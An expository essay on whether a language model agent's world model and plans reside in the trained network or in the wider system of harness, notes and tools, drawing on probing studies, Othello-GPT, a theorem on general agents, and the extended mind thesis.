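# Where a Language Model Agent Keeps Its World Model and Plans: the Network or the Whole System

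## The parts of a language model agent, and what locating a plan means

A language model agent is a software system that uses a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, to carry out a task over many steps. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and passes the results back as new input. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's short definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent whose tools read and write files and execute programs is a coding agent.

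An agent that spends fifty steps repairing a program needs information about how the program behaves and what remains to be done. Researchers disagree about where that information is. Some look for it inside the trained network, while others think they should analyse the whole running system, including its written notes and tools. Still others hold that researchers should not assign a plan to a place until they have changed something there and observed the effect.

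Some of the disagreement is about words. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, points out that if a language model gets its sums right because someone attached a calculator, "language models can do arithmetic" is at best under-specified. So it helps to distinguish three things. The network is the trained language model. The harness (also called the "scaffold") is the ordinary software that builds the network's input, runs its tool calls and stores its notes. The running agent is the network, harness, tools and stored text working together on a task.

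### One step of the loop

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the construction as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness more strictly, requiring a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, a way to manage what enters and leaves the network's input, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

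*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. We number the calls to the network $t = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ Each step runs as follows.

The harness first assembles the context $c_t$, which is all the text the network receives in that call. In Codex this includes general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory, the user's request and everything that has happened since. The network then produces an output $y_t$, which may contain visible reasoning, a request for a tool, or a final message to the user. If $y_t$ requests a tool, the harness extracts the action $a_t$ and runs it. The environment (files, programs, websites) changes from $e_t$ to $e_{t+1}$, and the tool returns some text $o_t$, the observation. Last, the harness saves what happened. In symbols:

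$$c_t = A(m_t)$$
$$y_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$$
$$e_{t+1} = E(e_t, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = W(m_t, y_t, o_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $m_t$ for everything the harness stores at step $t$. This consists of the transcript of the current task and external memory, meaning files, databases or notes that outlast the task. $A$ is the rule for assembling a context and $W$ is the rule for writing to memory. In the simplest case $W$ only appends $y_t$ and $o_t$ to the transcript, which is what Codex does until the transcript gets too long. The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from". The network gives probabilities and the software samples from them, so the same context can lead to different outputs on different runs. The recorded sequence of outputs, tool calls and observations is the agent's trajectory.

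*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) presents the same content in a more compact formalism. It combines memory and environment into a single state, with one function from states to prompts and another from a state and an output to the next state. On this account, the network has no state of its own from turn to turn, and the harness supplies "the appearance of statefulness". O'Connor also builds an agent in which the network's output is the program that determines the next context. In that agent, the network wrote $A$ and $W$ one step earlier, so the designer can choose how much of the loop to call "harness".

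The equations leave out two kinds of change. Other people and programs can change the environment while the agent is working, and memory can change without the agent taking a step. For example, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and curates the memory store.

One consequence of the equations matters for everything that follows. Given the context, the network's output does not depend further on memory or environment:

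$$p(y_t \mid c_t, m_t, e_t) = p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$$

A file that hasn't been loaded into the context cannot affect the next output, however relevant it is. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) builds the same restriction into a formal model of agent computation, in which only values in the active context can directly enter a call. The restriction doesn't settle where a plan is located, since those who locate it in the network will stress that every decision passes through $p_\theta$, and those who favor the whole system will stress that the system had to produce $c_t$ first.

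### What persists between calls

The weights $\theta$ stay the same between calls, while memory and the environment persist but change. The harness builds a new context for each call, usually from much the same material.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which an append-only log of every event sits outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event, so nothing inside the harness process needs to survive. The log can be much longer than the context window (the most text the network can take in one call), and the harness fetches slices of the log as needed.

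People use "in the weights" loosely for three different things. Weights are the numbers that training fixed, and they are the same for every user and task. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular context, one long vector for each token (a word or word fragment) at each layer. Context is the text itself. The weights contain the fact that Python counts list positions from zero, while the fact that a certain test failed two minutes ago is in the context and not in the weights. If the network has combined the two into something like "an off-by-one error caused this failure" before writing any of it, that conclusion is in the activations.

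Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, draws a related distinction between parametric memory (the weights), contextual memory and external memory. Lin also clarifies that calling a language model "stateless" means only that its weights stay fixed during use. The deployed product does not necessarily forget everything, because it may store a great deal outside the network.

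Activations are missing from Lin's list, reasonably enough, since they belong to a single call. But their disappearance is less final than it sounds. The network produces $y_t$ one token at a time, each conditioned on the context and on the tokens before it:

$$p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_{t,i} \mid c_t, y_{t,1}, \ldots, y_{t,i-1})$$

In a standard transformer, the architecture behind these models, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position. Codex keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that the server can reuse its earlier computation. The activations for that prefix are essentially the same whether the server reuses or recomputes them. An unwritten plan can therefore, in effect, outlast a call, as long as the text that produced it stays in the context word for word.

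When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter list of items. From then on, only that list carries over. It includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". So even with a complete copy of the stored items, an outside reader could not read everything that goes into the next call.

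### Rules, state and plan

An agent's world model is information that lets it predict what its actions will do. It consists of general rules for how the world changes and a record of the current state. A plan is a representation of several future steps that influences which steps the agent takes. Locating the world model and the plan therefore means locating three things, which can be in different places. For example, someone playing chess by post may have the rules in their head, the current position on a board and their planned moves on paper.

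Much of the research literature covers only one of the three. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give perhaps the most careful definition of a world model inside a network. Split the network's computation in two, with $f_1$ taking the input to some internal activations $Z$ and $f_2$ taking $Z$ to the output. Let $\alpha$ be the process by which the world $W$ produces the input. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there is a simple function $g$, for instance a linear one, that reads off from $Z$ a simplified description of the world:

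$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))) \quad \text{for each state } w \text{ of the world}$$

where $\varphi$ is the simplification itself, say from a real living room to a robot's position on a floor plan. The definition concerns the state alone. Li and colleagues explicitly leave the effects of actions to future work. A study that meets their criteria has found a record of how things are, and it would take further evidence to show that the network also represents how things change.

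On the other side, *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) places "world state, transition dynamics, and feedback signals" in repositories, simulators, tests and logs that the agent can run and query. For coding agents this is partly true. To find out whether a patch works, the agent runs the tests, and the environment function $E$ computes the result, so the network doesn't have to predict it. But proposing a patch worth testing draws on general regularities about code that only the weights supply. The standing rules therefore seem to be in at least two places, the environment and the weights.

 

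Codex has a built-in tool, `update_plan`, that the network uses to write out a task plan. By the definition above, that text is a plan only if it influences the steps that follow.

### Encoded and used

Information is encoded in some part of an agent if an observer can read it from that part. The agent uses the information if changing it changes what the agent does.

The standard tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a given piece of information from them. The simplest kind takes an activation vector $h$ and computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, a probability between 0 and 1, where $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22,714 trajectories from two open models working on real software tasks and trained probes to tell whether the program, in its current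 state, would pass its tests. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen passing case above a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.5, which suggests that the original probe had found a signal in the activations rather than simply fitting noise.

The information is therefore encoded, but Silva and colleagues are clear that their result does not show that the agent uses it. Li and colleagues explain how information can be encoded without being used. In their example, the activations have two parts, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. $Z_1$ contains a perfect description of the world, but the rest of the network uses only $Z_2$. A probe on $Z_1$ would succeed even though the description would have no effect on the network's output.

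An agent's context often contains the answer in plain words, such as "1 failed, 41 passed", so a probe may be picking up a copy of text the network has just read. Shuffling labels does not test for this. Li and colleagues guard against it by counting a world model as "learned" only if an equally simple function can't extract it directly from the input.

Showing that a system uses the information it encodes requires an intervention, a deliberate change to one part with the rest held fixed. Li and colleagues retell a classic small example from a 2017 study by Alec Radford and colleagues of a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron's activation tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

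*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how interventions on activations can remove or insert information. Amnesic probing erases whatever a probe can read and checks whether behaviour changes, which tests whether the network relies on that information. Activation patching copies the relevant component from one run into another and checks whether the output shifts to match, which tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who introduced amnesic probing, concluded that a probe's performance is not correlated with the property's importance to the task. As a control, they deleted the same number of directions at random, since any damage to the activations might change behaviour a little.

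Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what affects the model's answers. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B factual statements to judge true or false, with instructions to answer wrongly, and took an existing probe for truth. They broke the activations down into 16,384 candidate features and ranked them by how closely they line up with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while deleting features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. On held-out data the contrast was weaker, 12% against 8.5%, so the features that only the probe relied on did have some effect. Still, a high probe score would not have been enough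 to identify the features that matter to the model's answers.

Memory is easier to intervene on than activations because it is usually text. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied conversational agents that keep long-term notes. They replaced one of the agent's answers with a matched correct or wrong version, and controlled separately whether the wrong one reached the notes, the user's next question, or both. Repairing the notes afterwards removed 70.2% of the remaining error, repairing the questions removed 27.5%, and repairing both removed 98.3%. The first two figures add up to nearly the third, so the notes and the questions accounted for largely separate parts of the error. The models were small and the dialogues were constructed, so the split could differ elsewhere, but the method can be applied to any agent whose notes an experimenter can edit. The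 swap test extends this idea by exchanging one part of an agent and checking whether the behaviour moves with it.

### A coding agent fixes a bug

Suppose a user reports to a coding agent that a program reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The agent has a notes file from earlier sessions and a suite of 42 tests. This arrangement is common. AI Engineer, a conference series, describes long-running coding agents that keep a progress file, a version-controlled repository and flags showing which features pass their tests. These agents read the progress file at the start of each session.

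The first call contains the request and the harness's standard instructions. The network outputs a command to read the notes, which include a warning that the sample data need regenerating after any change to the date parser. The agent then runs the tests, one of which fails, and opens `dates.py`. It writes in its scratchpad that it will swap day and month, regenerate the sample data and rerun the tests. The scratchpad is text the agent produces for its own later use within the task. The agent makes the edit and saves the line "parser fixed, sample data still to do" to the notes, and then the session ends. A new session starts with an empty transcript.

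| Information | At the first call | After reading and testing | Just after the edit | Start of next session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How Python and the test tool behave (rule) | Weights | Weights | Weights | Weights |
| Sample data need regenerating after parser changes (rule) | Notes file | Notes file and context | Notes file and context | Notes file |
| Text of `dates.py` (state) | Disk | Disk and context | New version on disk; old version and the edit in context | Disk |
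| Which tests fail (state) | Nowhere in writing; the code on disk determines it | Context | Context, but out of date | Nowhere in writing |
| What to do next (plan) | Activations, if anywhere | Scratchpad, perhaps activations too | Scratchpad, perhaps activations too | Notes file |

While a call is running, the activations also hold some version of whatever is in the context. The table lists them only where they might contain something that isn't written down.

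Probing is most informative just after the edit, when the context still contains the old test result and the true result depends on files on disk that no one has tested yet. If a probe on the activations gets the new result right at that point, the network has computed something about the effect of its own edit. A probe that succeeds only after the tests have run again may just be picking up the result from the transcript. Silva and colleagues give every token between one edit and the next the same label, so their headline score combines tokens from before and after the tests are rerun.

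The notes file also raises the question of where the agent's memory ends and its environment begins. It sits on the same disk as `dates.py`, and the agent may use the same tool to write to both. Counting the notes as memory $m$ and the code as environment $e$ is a convention based on what each file is for. Trott asks the same question about the web pages behind an agent's search tool, and links it to the extended mind thesis, which holds that a notebook can be part of a person's mind.

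To test whether the agent uses the saved line when it plans at the start of the second session, an experimenter could change the line to "parser fixed, documentation still to do" and leave everything else alone. If the agent then writes documentation, it used the line. If it still regenerates the sample data, it may have ignored the line, or it may have rebuilt the same plan from the standing warning in the notes and a fresh run of the tests. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to change the warning and the test output too, separately and together, much as Xiao and colleagues did with notes and questions.

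A cruder version of this experiment often happens in ordinary use. If someone regenerates the sample data by hand and forgets to update the notes, the notes file no longer matches the disk, and the next session starts from the notes. Course slides from UT Austin advise students to delete obsolete notes because stale instructions mislead every later session.

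## The case for looking in the network

A stale line in a notes file causes trouble only when the harness loads it into the context and the network acts on it. The effect of stored text therefore depends on the network that reads it, which is a strong argument for looking for an agent's world model and plans inside the network. Suppose the agent from the date-parser example reads "sample data still to do" and regenerates the sample data. The note does not contain the command to run, the folder to run it in, or the reason the parser fix made the old data wrong. The network has to supply these or work out where to find them.

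The network also determines most of what goes into the notes. A harness can log tool output automatically, but the network has to write a line such as "parser fixed", and it can later read a note and act against it. On this view, someone who wants to know why an agent took a step should study the network, because it selects what to write down and what to do about it afterwards.

The network is also the only part of the system that holds the general knowledge an agent brings to every task. An agent that loses its notes file will work more slowly, but it can still read Python and repair the parser. If its trained network were replaced with an untrained one, even excellent notes would be useless. External memory can also carry facts from one task to the next if a designer has provided it, but the agent needs the network's general knowledge to use them.

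Experiments that swap one network for another give some support for looking in the network. *MAP* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve off-the-shelf networks in the same harness, a simple loop of written thought and action, on tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. GPT-4o-mini completed 21.9% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 96.6%. But a better harness raised GPT-4o-mini to 46.2% without changing its weights, so the harness clearly matters too.

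The argument from inert notes also doesn't show that the network contains a world model. An agent needs its network to use any world model, but the notes could still hold one, just as a road map in a drawer still shows the roads. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out whether it contains a world model.

### Othello-GPT

In 2022, researchers disagreed about whether networks trained to predict text learn anything beyond surface statistics. The founding result came from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which used the board game Othello as a test. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip many discs, so the legal moves depend on the discs' current colours as well as which squares have been played.

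Othello-GPT is an eight-layer network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no board or rules provided, and the network's only task was to predict a legal next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check for memorisation, another copy was trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

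Next they trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network stayed at about 26%. So the network encoded the board, though apparently in a complicated form.

The editing experiment made the result famous. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe read a different state for it. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers otherwise drew on unedited activations and partly undid the change. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared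 with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. On boards that no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network can't have memorized those positions in training, so its predictions must depend on the board that the probe reads.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed. The model predicts moves for both sides in turn, and its activations record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. To flip a disc in the model's representation, Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors per position.

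They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits to its internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so the network still used this working world model, but it seemed to have other ways of finding legal moves and to bypass the model some of the time.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test on seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. Othello-GPT is now an older result, and it bears only indirectly on agents. The probes recovered a state, which is only part of a world model. Training rewarded legal moves rather than good ones, so it did not require planning. The list of moves determines the position but does not describe it, so the network, which had no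 notes, tools or scratchpad, had to compute the board internally. An agent that can run a program to print the board does not need to do this.

### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) present a much more general result in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. The world model here is a set of rules for how the environment changes, which the Othello probes left out. The theorem contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations.

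The environment has a finite set of states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities stay fixed over time, the agent can reach every state from every other, and it sees the full state. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must reach the subgoals in a sequence in order, each either now, at the next step or eventually. The goal's depth, $n$, is the length of its longest sequence. The agent is a policy $\pi$, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal $\psi$ and returns an action.

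The theorem requires competence on every goal up to depth $n$:

$$P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi')$$

The number $\delta$ limits the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time and $\delta = 0.1$, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The condition places no requirements on the agent's architecture or training.

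To extract the model, an experimenter in effect offers the agent bets. The experimenter picks one transition with unknown probability $p$ and sets a goal that involves ten attempts at it. The agent can succeed either by starting with a "low" action and then getting the outcome at most $r$ times, or by starting with a "high" action and then getting it more than $r$ times. Its first action shows which option it has chosen.

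Suppose $p = 0.3$. For $r = 2$, the chance of more than two successes in ten is about 62%, so a perfect agent bets high. For $r = 3$, the chance of at most three is about 65%, so it bets low. The switch between 2 and 3 puts the typical number of successes at three in ten, which gives an estimate of 0.3. The experimenter can make this estimate from the agent's first actions alone, without watching any attempts. An imperfect agent may choose the worse bet when the odds are close, which makes the switching point less clear and the estimate less precise.

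Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 100, the error is at most about 0.07. The bound is nearly the same for an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, if its goals have depth 1,000. Deeper goals can therefore compensate for a high failure rate. For a transition with probability 0.001, however, the bound at depth 100 and $\delta = 0.1$ is almost 0.005, about five times the probability itself, so a capable agent can be quite wrong about unlikely outcomes.

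The bound breaks down at depth 1 because an agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is most likely to reach the state it wants, but not how likely. A second theorem shows that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's behaviour.

Real agents fail completely at some goals, which violates the competence condition. Richens and colleagues tested the method on such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error was still low, and it shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula. This is encouraging, although the environment is far simpler than a software repository.

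The theorem also assumes that the agent is deterministic and observes its whole environment, whereas language model agents sample their outputs at random and see only part of theirs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The extended theorem requires $\delta$ below one half, because an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could toss a coin on every bet, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

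The result also holds even if all states look the same to the agent, an odd consequence that Cifuentes discusses. On the betting goals, the agent can place its bet and then move at random until the attempts are over, so it only has to know which bet is better. Because the goals refer to the true states, the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world, and a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. Coding agents often work under both conditions, since their users judge them by test results and pay for their time.

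### Which policy the theorem describes

Richens and colleagues write that a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model in its activations, "as the policy is a function of those activations". This follows for a network that acts alone. The policy of a running agent, however, also depends on its memory, tools and harness, and the theorem does not exclude them. It allows a policy to depend on the whole history in any way, including through notes the agent keeps.

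An agent could have a file that lists every transition probability and a planning program that computes the best action for any goal. Its network would only pass the goal to the program and carry out the action that comes back. This agent could meet the competence condition perfectly, and an experimenter offering bets would recover the transition probabilities from its choices. But those probabilities would all have come from the file, and without it the agent could no longer bet well. During each call, the network's activations would need to represent only the action that the program had just recommended.

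For an agent that looks things up, whether the theorem applies depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the whole system, the theorem applies but leaves the location open. A defender of the network might reply that the file and the program belong to the environment, so the network alone is the agent. Opening the file would then count as an action. The betting goals require the agent to commit itself with its very first action, so a network that consults the planner first fails them. It therefore doesn't meet the competence condition, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

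If the agent still passes with its memory empty and its tools switched off, the result does bear on location, because the weights are then the only possible source of the transition probabilities. The network might still use the scratchpad, and not only its activations, to work out its bet. However, Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

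### How training moves planning into the weights

Whether a network could pass such a closed-book test depends heavily on its training, and developers have been training networks to do more of the planning. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) surveys this change and distinguishes two designs. In a pipeline, hand-written logic controls the network, and the agent's action is $a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the network's policy. In a "model-native" agent, the agent's policy is the network's policy, $\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$.

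In LLM+P, an early pipeline, the network translated a request into a formal planning language, and a conventional planning program outside the network then found the sequence of steps. Someone probing that network might have found a description of the problem, but the program computed the solution. OpenAI and DeepSeek instead trained o1 and R1 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. For R1, rewards based on the final answer were enough for the network to learn to break problems into steps without an outside planner.

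Sang and colleagues also explain why this kind of training could put rules for how the environment changes into the weights. Records of people using software show what people tend to do in a given situation. An agent that learns by acting also sees the consequences of its own actions and can learn to predict them.

The equation $\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$ overstates the case, since a model-native agent still needs a harness. Training puts the ability to plan in the weights, but a reasoning model usually works out any particular plan in writing. In 2025 Sang and colleagues still listed planning within hidden activations as a direction for future research. Some agents also have more than one network. In AI-SearchPlanner, a system Sang and colleagues describe, a small trained network plans the searches and a larger one with frozen weights answers the question, so examining only the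 larger network would miss the search plan.

MAP is a more direct test, because Liu and colleagues first built a world model outside the network and then tried to train it into the network. Their agent explores before starting a task. It writes down general rules of the environment, such as which commands are valid, and then a map of its particular surroundings, including where objects are and what each one can do. It then acts with both texts in its context. In one ALFWorld task, an agent without a map mistook a mug for the cup it needed and failed after 37 steps, while an agent with a map finished in seven.

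They then had stronger models produce about 2,000 of these map-then-act trajectories and trained a network with four billion parameters on them. For comparison, they trained a second copy on 2,000 expert solutions that contained no mapping. The table gives success rates in percent on ALFWorld and two other text environments, TextCraft (crafting recipes) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments).

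| Training | ALFWorld, no map / map | TextCraft, no map / map | ScienceWorld, no map / map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 58.5 / 71.5 | 35.6 / 59.6 | 1.5 / 11.4 |
| Expert solutions | 78.2 / 84.3 | 70.1 / 79.4 | 16.9 / 23.6 |
| Map-then-act trajectories | 87.1 / 94.1 | 91.2 / 95.6 | 35.0 / 40.5 |

In all three environments, the network trained on maps does better without the separate mapping stage than the original network does with it, so the training put something useful into the weights. But a written map still helps the trained network, and on ALFWorld it removes more than half of the remaining failures.

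The reason is probably that only part of a map can move into the weights. The ALFWorld test used households that were not in the training data, so the weights can't contain the location of a cup in a test kitchen. They can contain a habit of looking around and rules that hold in every household, such as having to go to a place before picking anything up there. This fits another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues moved the target object halfway through a task. Success fell from 78.2% to 64.8% for the network trained on expert solutions, but only from 87.1% to 79.5% for the one trained on maps. The network trained on maps was also more likely to search somewhere else.

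Liu and colleagues measured success but did not probe or edit the trained network, so none of this shows that it has a map in its activations. The network writes out its reasoning before it acts, so it may be keeping an informal map in its scratchpad.

The weights help much less when the rules are new. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of abstract games without instructions, so the agent had to work out each game's rules by playing and then keep them in its context. Claude 4.6 Opus scored zero on 19 of the 25 games in the simple loop. With the same weights and an added mapping stage, it improved on 22 of the 25, though its scores stayed low.

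Training can also produce the appearance of an internal world model without the substance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, wanted a network with two billion parameters to forecast the results of its plan before acting. When they trained it only on examples in the right format, it wrote plausible forecasts that had little to do with what happened next. Their remedy was to start earlier. They took a large collection of agent trajectories and inserted, before selected actions, a summary of what actually followed, so that the network had to learn to predict it. Later they used reinforcement learning to reward forecasts whose key events came true, and to score the network's stated confidence $q$ by

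$$R = I - (q - I)^2$$

where $I$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A network that states 80% confidence gets 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails, so overconfidence is expensive. The full procedure beat the other training methods they tried on search and mathematics tasks. The ability to forecast now comes from the weights, but each forecast is still a piece of text that the network writes before it acts. A probe could test whether the activations already encode the forecast before the first word of it appears.

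A finding about where one agent keeps its world model may therefore not still hold after the next round of training. The networks in the MAP comparison share an architecture and faced the same tasks in the same harness. A researcher who concluded from the original network that the rules of the household were mostly in the written map would have to check again after fine-tuning.

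## The case for analysing the whole system

An agent in an unfamiliar kitchen has to find out where the cups are and store their location, usually as text outside the network. People who want to analyse the whole system start from facts like this. If an agent's next ten steps depend on a file, an account of the network alone leaves out part of what determines them.

Leahy (2023) makes a strong version of this argument in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations how it computes its outputs. Leahy expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to learn as it goes and to move "massive parts" of its cognition into the environment. Reasoning about such a system would then also require a model of the environment and of how the system learns.

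One commenter objected that fetching data from outside the model would be slow, and that an AGI would do better to modify itself to become more intelligent. The person who answered strongly disagreed, but called the question a crux and acknowledged they might be wrong.

Agents have so far stored information much as Leahy expected. Codex and Anthropic's managed agents keep logs and files outside the network and don't change the weights during a task. Reading a small file usually takes milliseconds, while the call to the network that follows can take seconds, so latency hasn't been much of an obstacle. The commenter may still be partly right over longer periods, since developers keep training abilities into the weights between versions.

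Leahy's conclusion about the environment applies only beyond a single step, because the context and the network alone determine the probabilities of the next output. To predict the step after that, a researcher also has to know what the tool will return.

### Otto's notebook

An older, philosophical argument concerns people. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a person's mind can include things outside the body. A footnote lists them "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", with Clark first.

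Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, much as a coding agent runs tests to find out whether a patch works. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. If the implant's rotation counts as thinking, it is hard to see why the computer's rotation shouldn't. The implant's position inside the skull doesn't settle the question, because the dispute is about whether location matters.

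"The Extended Mind", by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, proposes what philosophers now call the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world belongs to the cognitive process if it does something we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head.

Besides the Tetris example, which is about processing, Clark and Chalmers give a famous example about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address in it and also walks to 53rd Street. Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the role for him that memory plays for her.

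They add a Twin Otto, whose body and brain are identical to Otto's. He once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks there. Editing one line in the date-parser agent's notes is an experiment of the same form.

One could instead say that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and acquires the belief about 53rd Street when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this takes "one step too many", because Otto consults the notebook so regularly that every explanation of his behaviour would include the same extra clause about it. With an agent, the clause is often worth keeping, because the look-up can fail if the harness loads an old copy of the notes or the network never opens them.

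### Does a notes file meet the conditions?

Clark and Chalmers don't think every notebook is part of someone's mind. They pick out four features of Otto's case:

- Constancy: he rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it.
- Access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
- Endorsement: he automatically accepts what he reads.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

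They regard past endorsement as open to argument, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or through tampering with their memory.

The date-parser agent's notes file satisfies constancy if the harness puts it into the context at the start of every session. If the network has to open the file itself, constancy depends on how often it does so, which a researcher can count from trajectories. Occasional lapses don't matter much, since Otto is without his notebook in the shower and Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps. But an agent that often starts work without its notes meets the condition less well, like a person who seldom looks in their diary.

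An agent can easily access a short file, because the whole text fits into its context. Clark and Chalmers imagine a friend of Inga's, Lucy, whose memory has a poor connection to the rest of her brain. They say she still believes what she can retrieve, but they would hesitate to say so if retrieval were a struggle with mixed results. An agent that has to search ten thousand notes may have the same difficulty. If its search terms don't match the wording of the warning about sample data, it will work as though the warning did not exist.

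Agents less clearly meet the endorsement condition, since the network can act against a note it has read. In the dialogues that Xiao and colleagues constructed, repairing the notes removed most of the remaining error, which suggests that those agents largely relied on what they had stored. An engineer might prefer them to rely on it less, because when the notes are out of date, an agent that checks the disk does better than one that automatically accepts them. An agent can therefore become more reliable by meeting this condition less well. Clark and Chalmers also ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and they leave the question open. The same question arises for agents whenever other programs can write to their notes.

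The line the agent wrote itself meets the condition of past endorsement if we drop the word "consciously", which nobody knows how to apply to a language model. Text that a user wrote does not meet it. A developer can also replace the network with a newer one and keep the notes, and nothing like this happens to Otto. The new network has never endorsed anything in the file, although the running agent has if it still counts as the same agent.

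Other stores meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Agent's own notes, loaded every session | User's instructions file, loaded every session | Large store of the agent's notes, reached by search | Web page found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent searches regularly | Rarely |
| Access | Yes | Yes | Depends on the search | Depends on the search |
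| Endorsement | Often | Usually | Often | Sometimes, and risky |
| Past endorsement | Yes | No | Yes | No |

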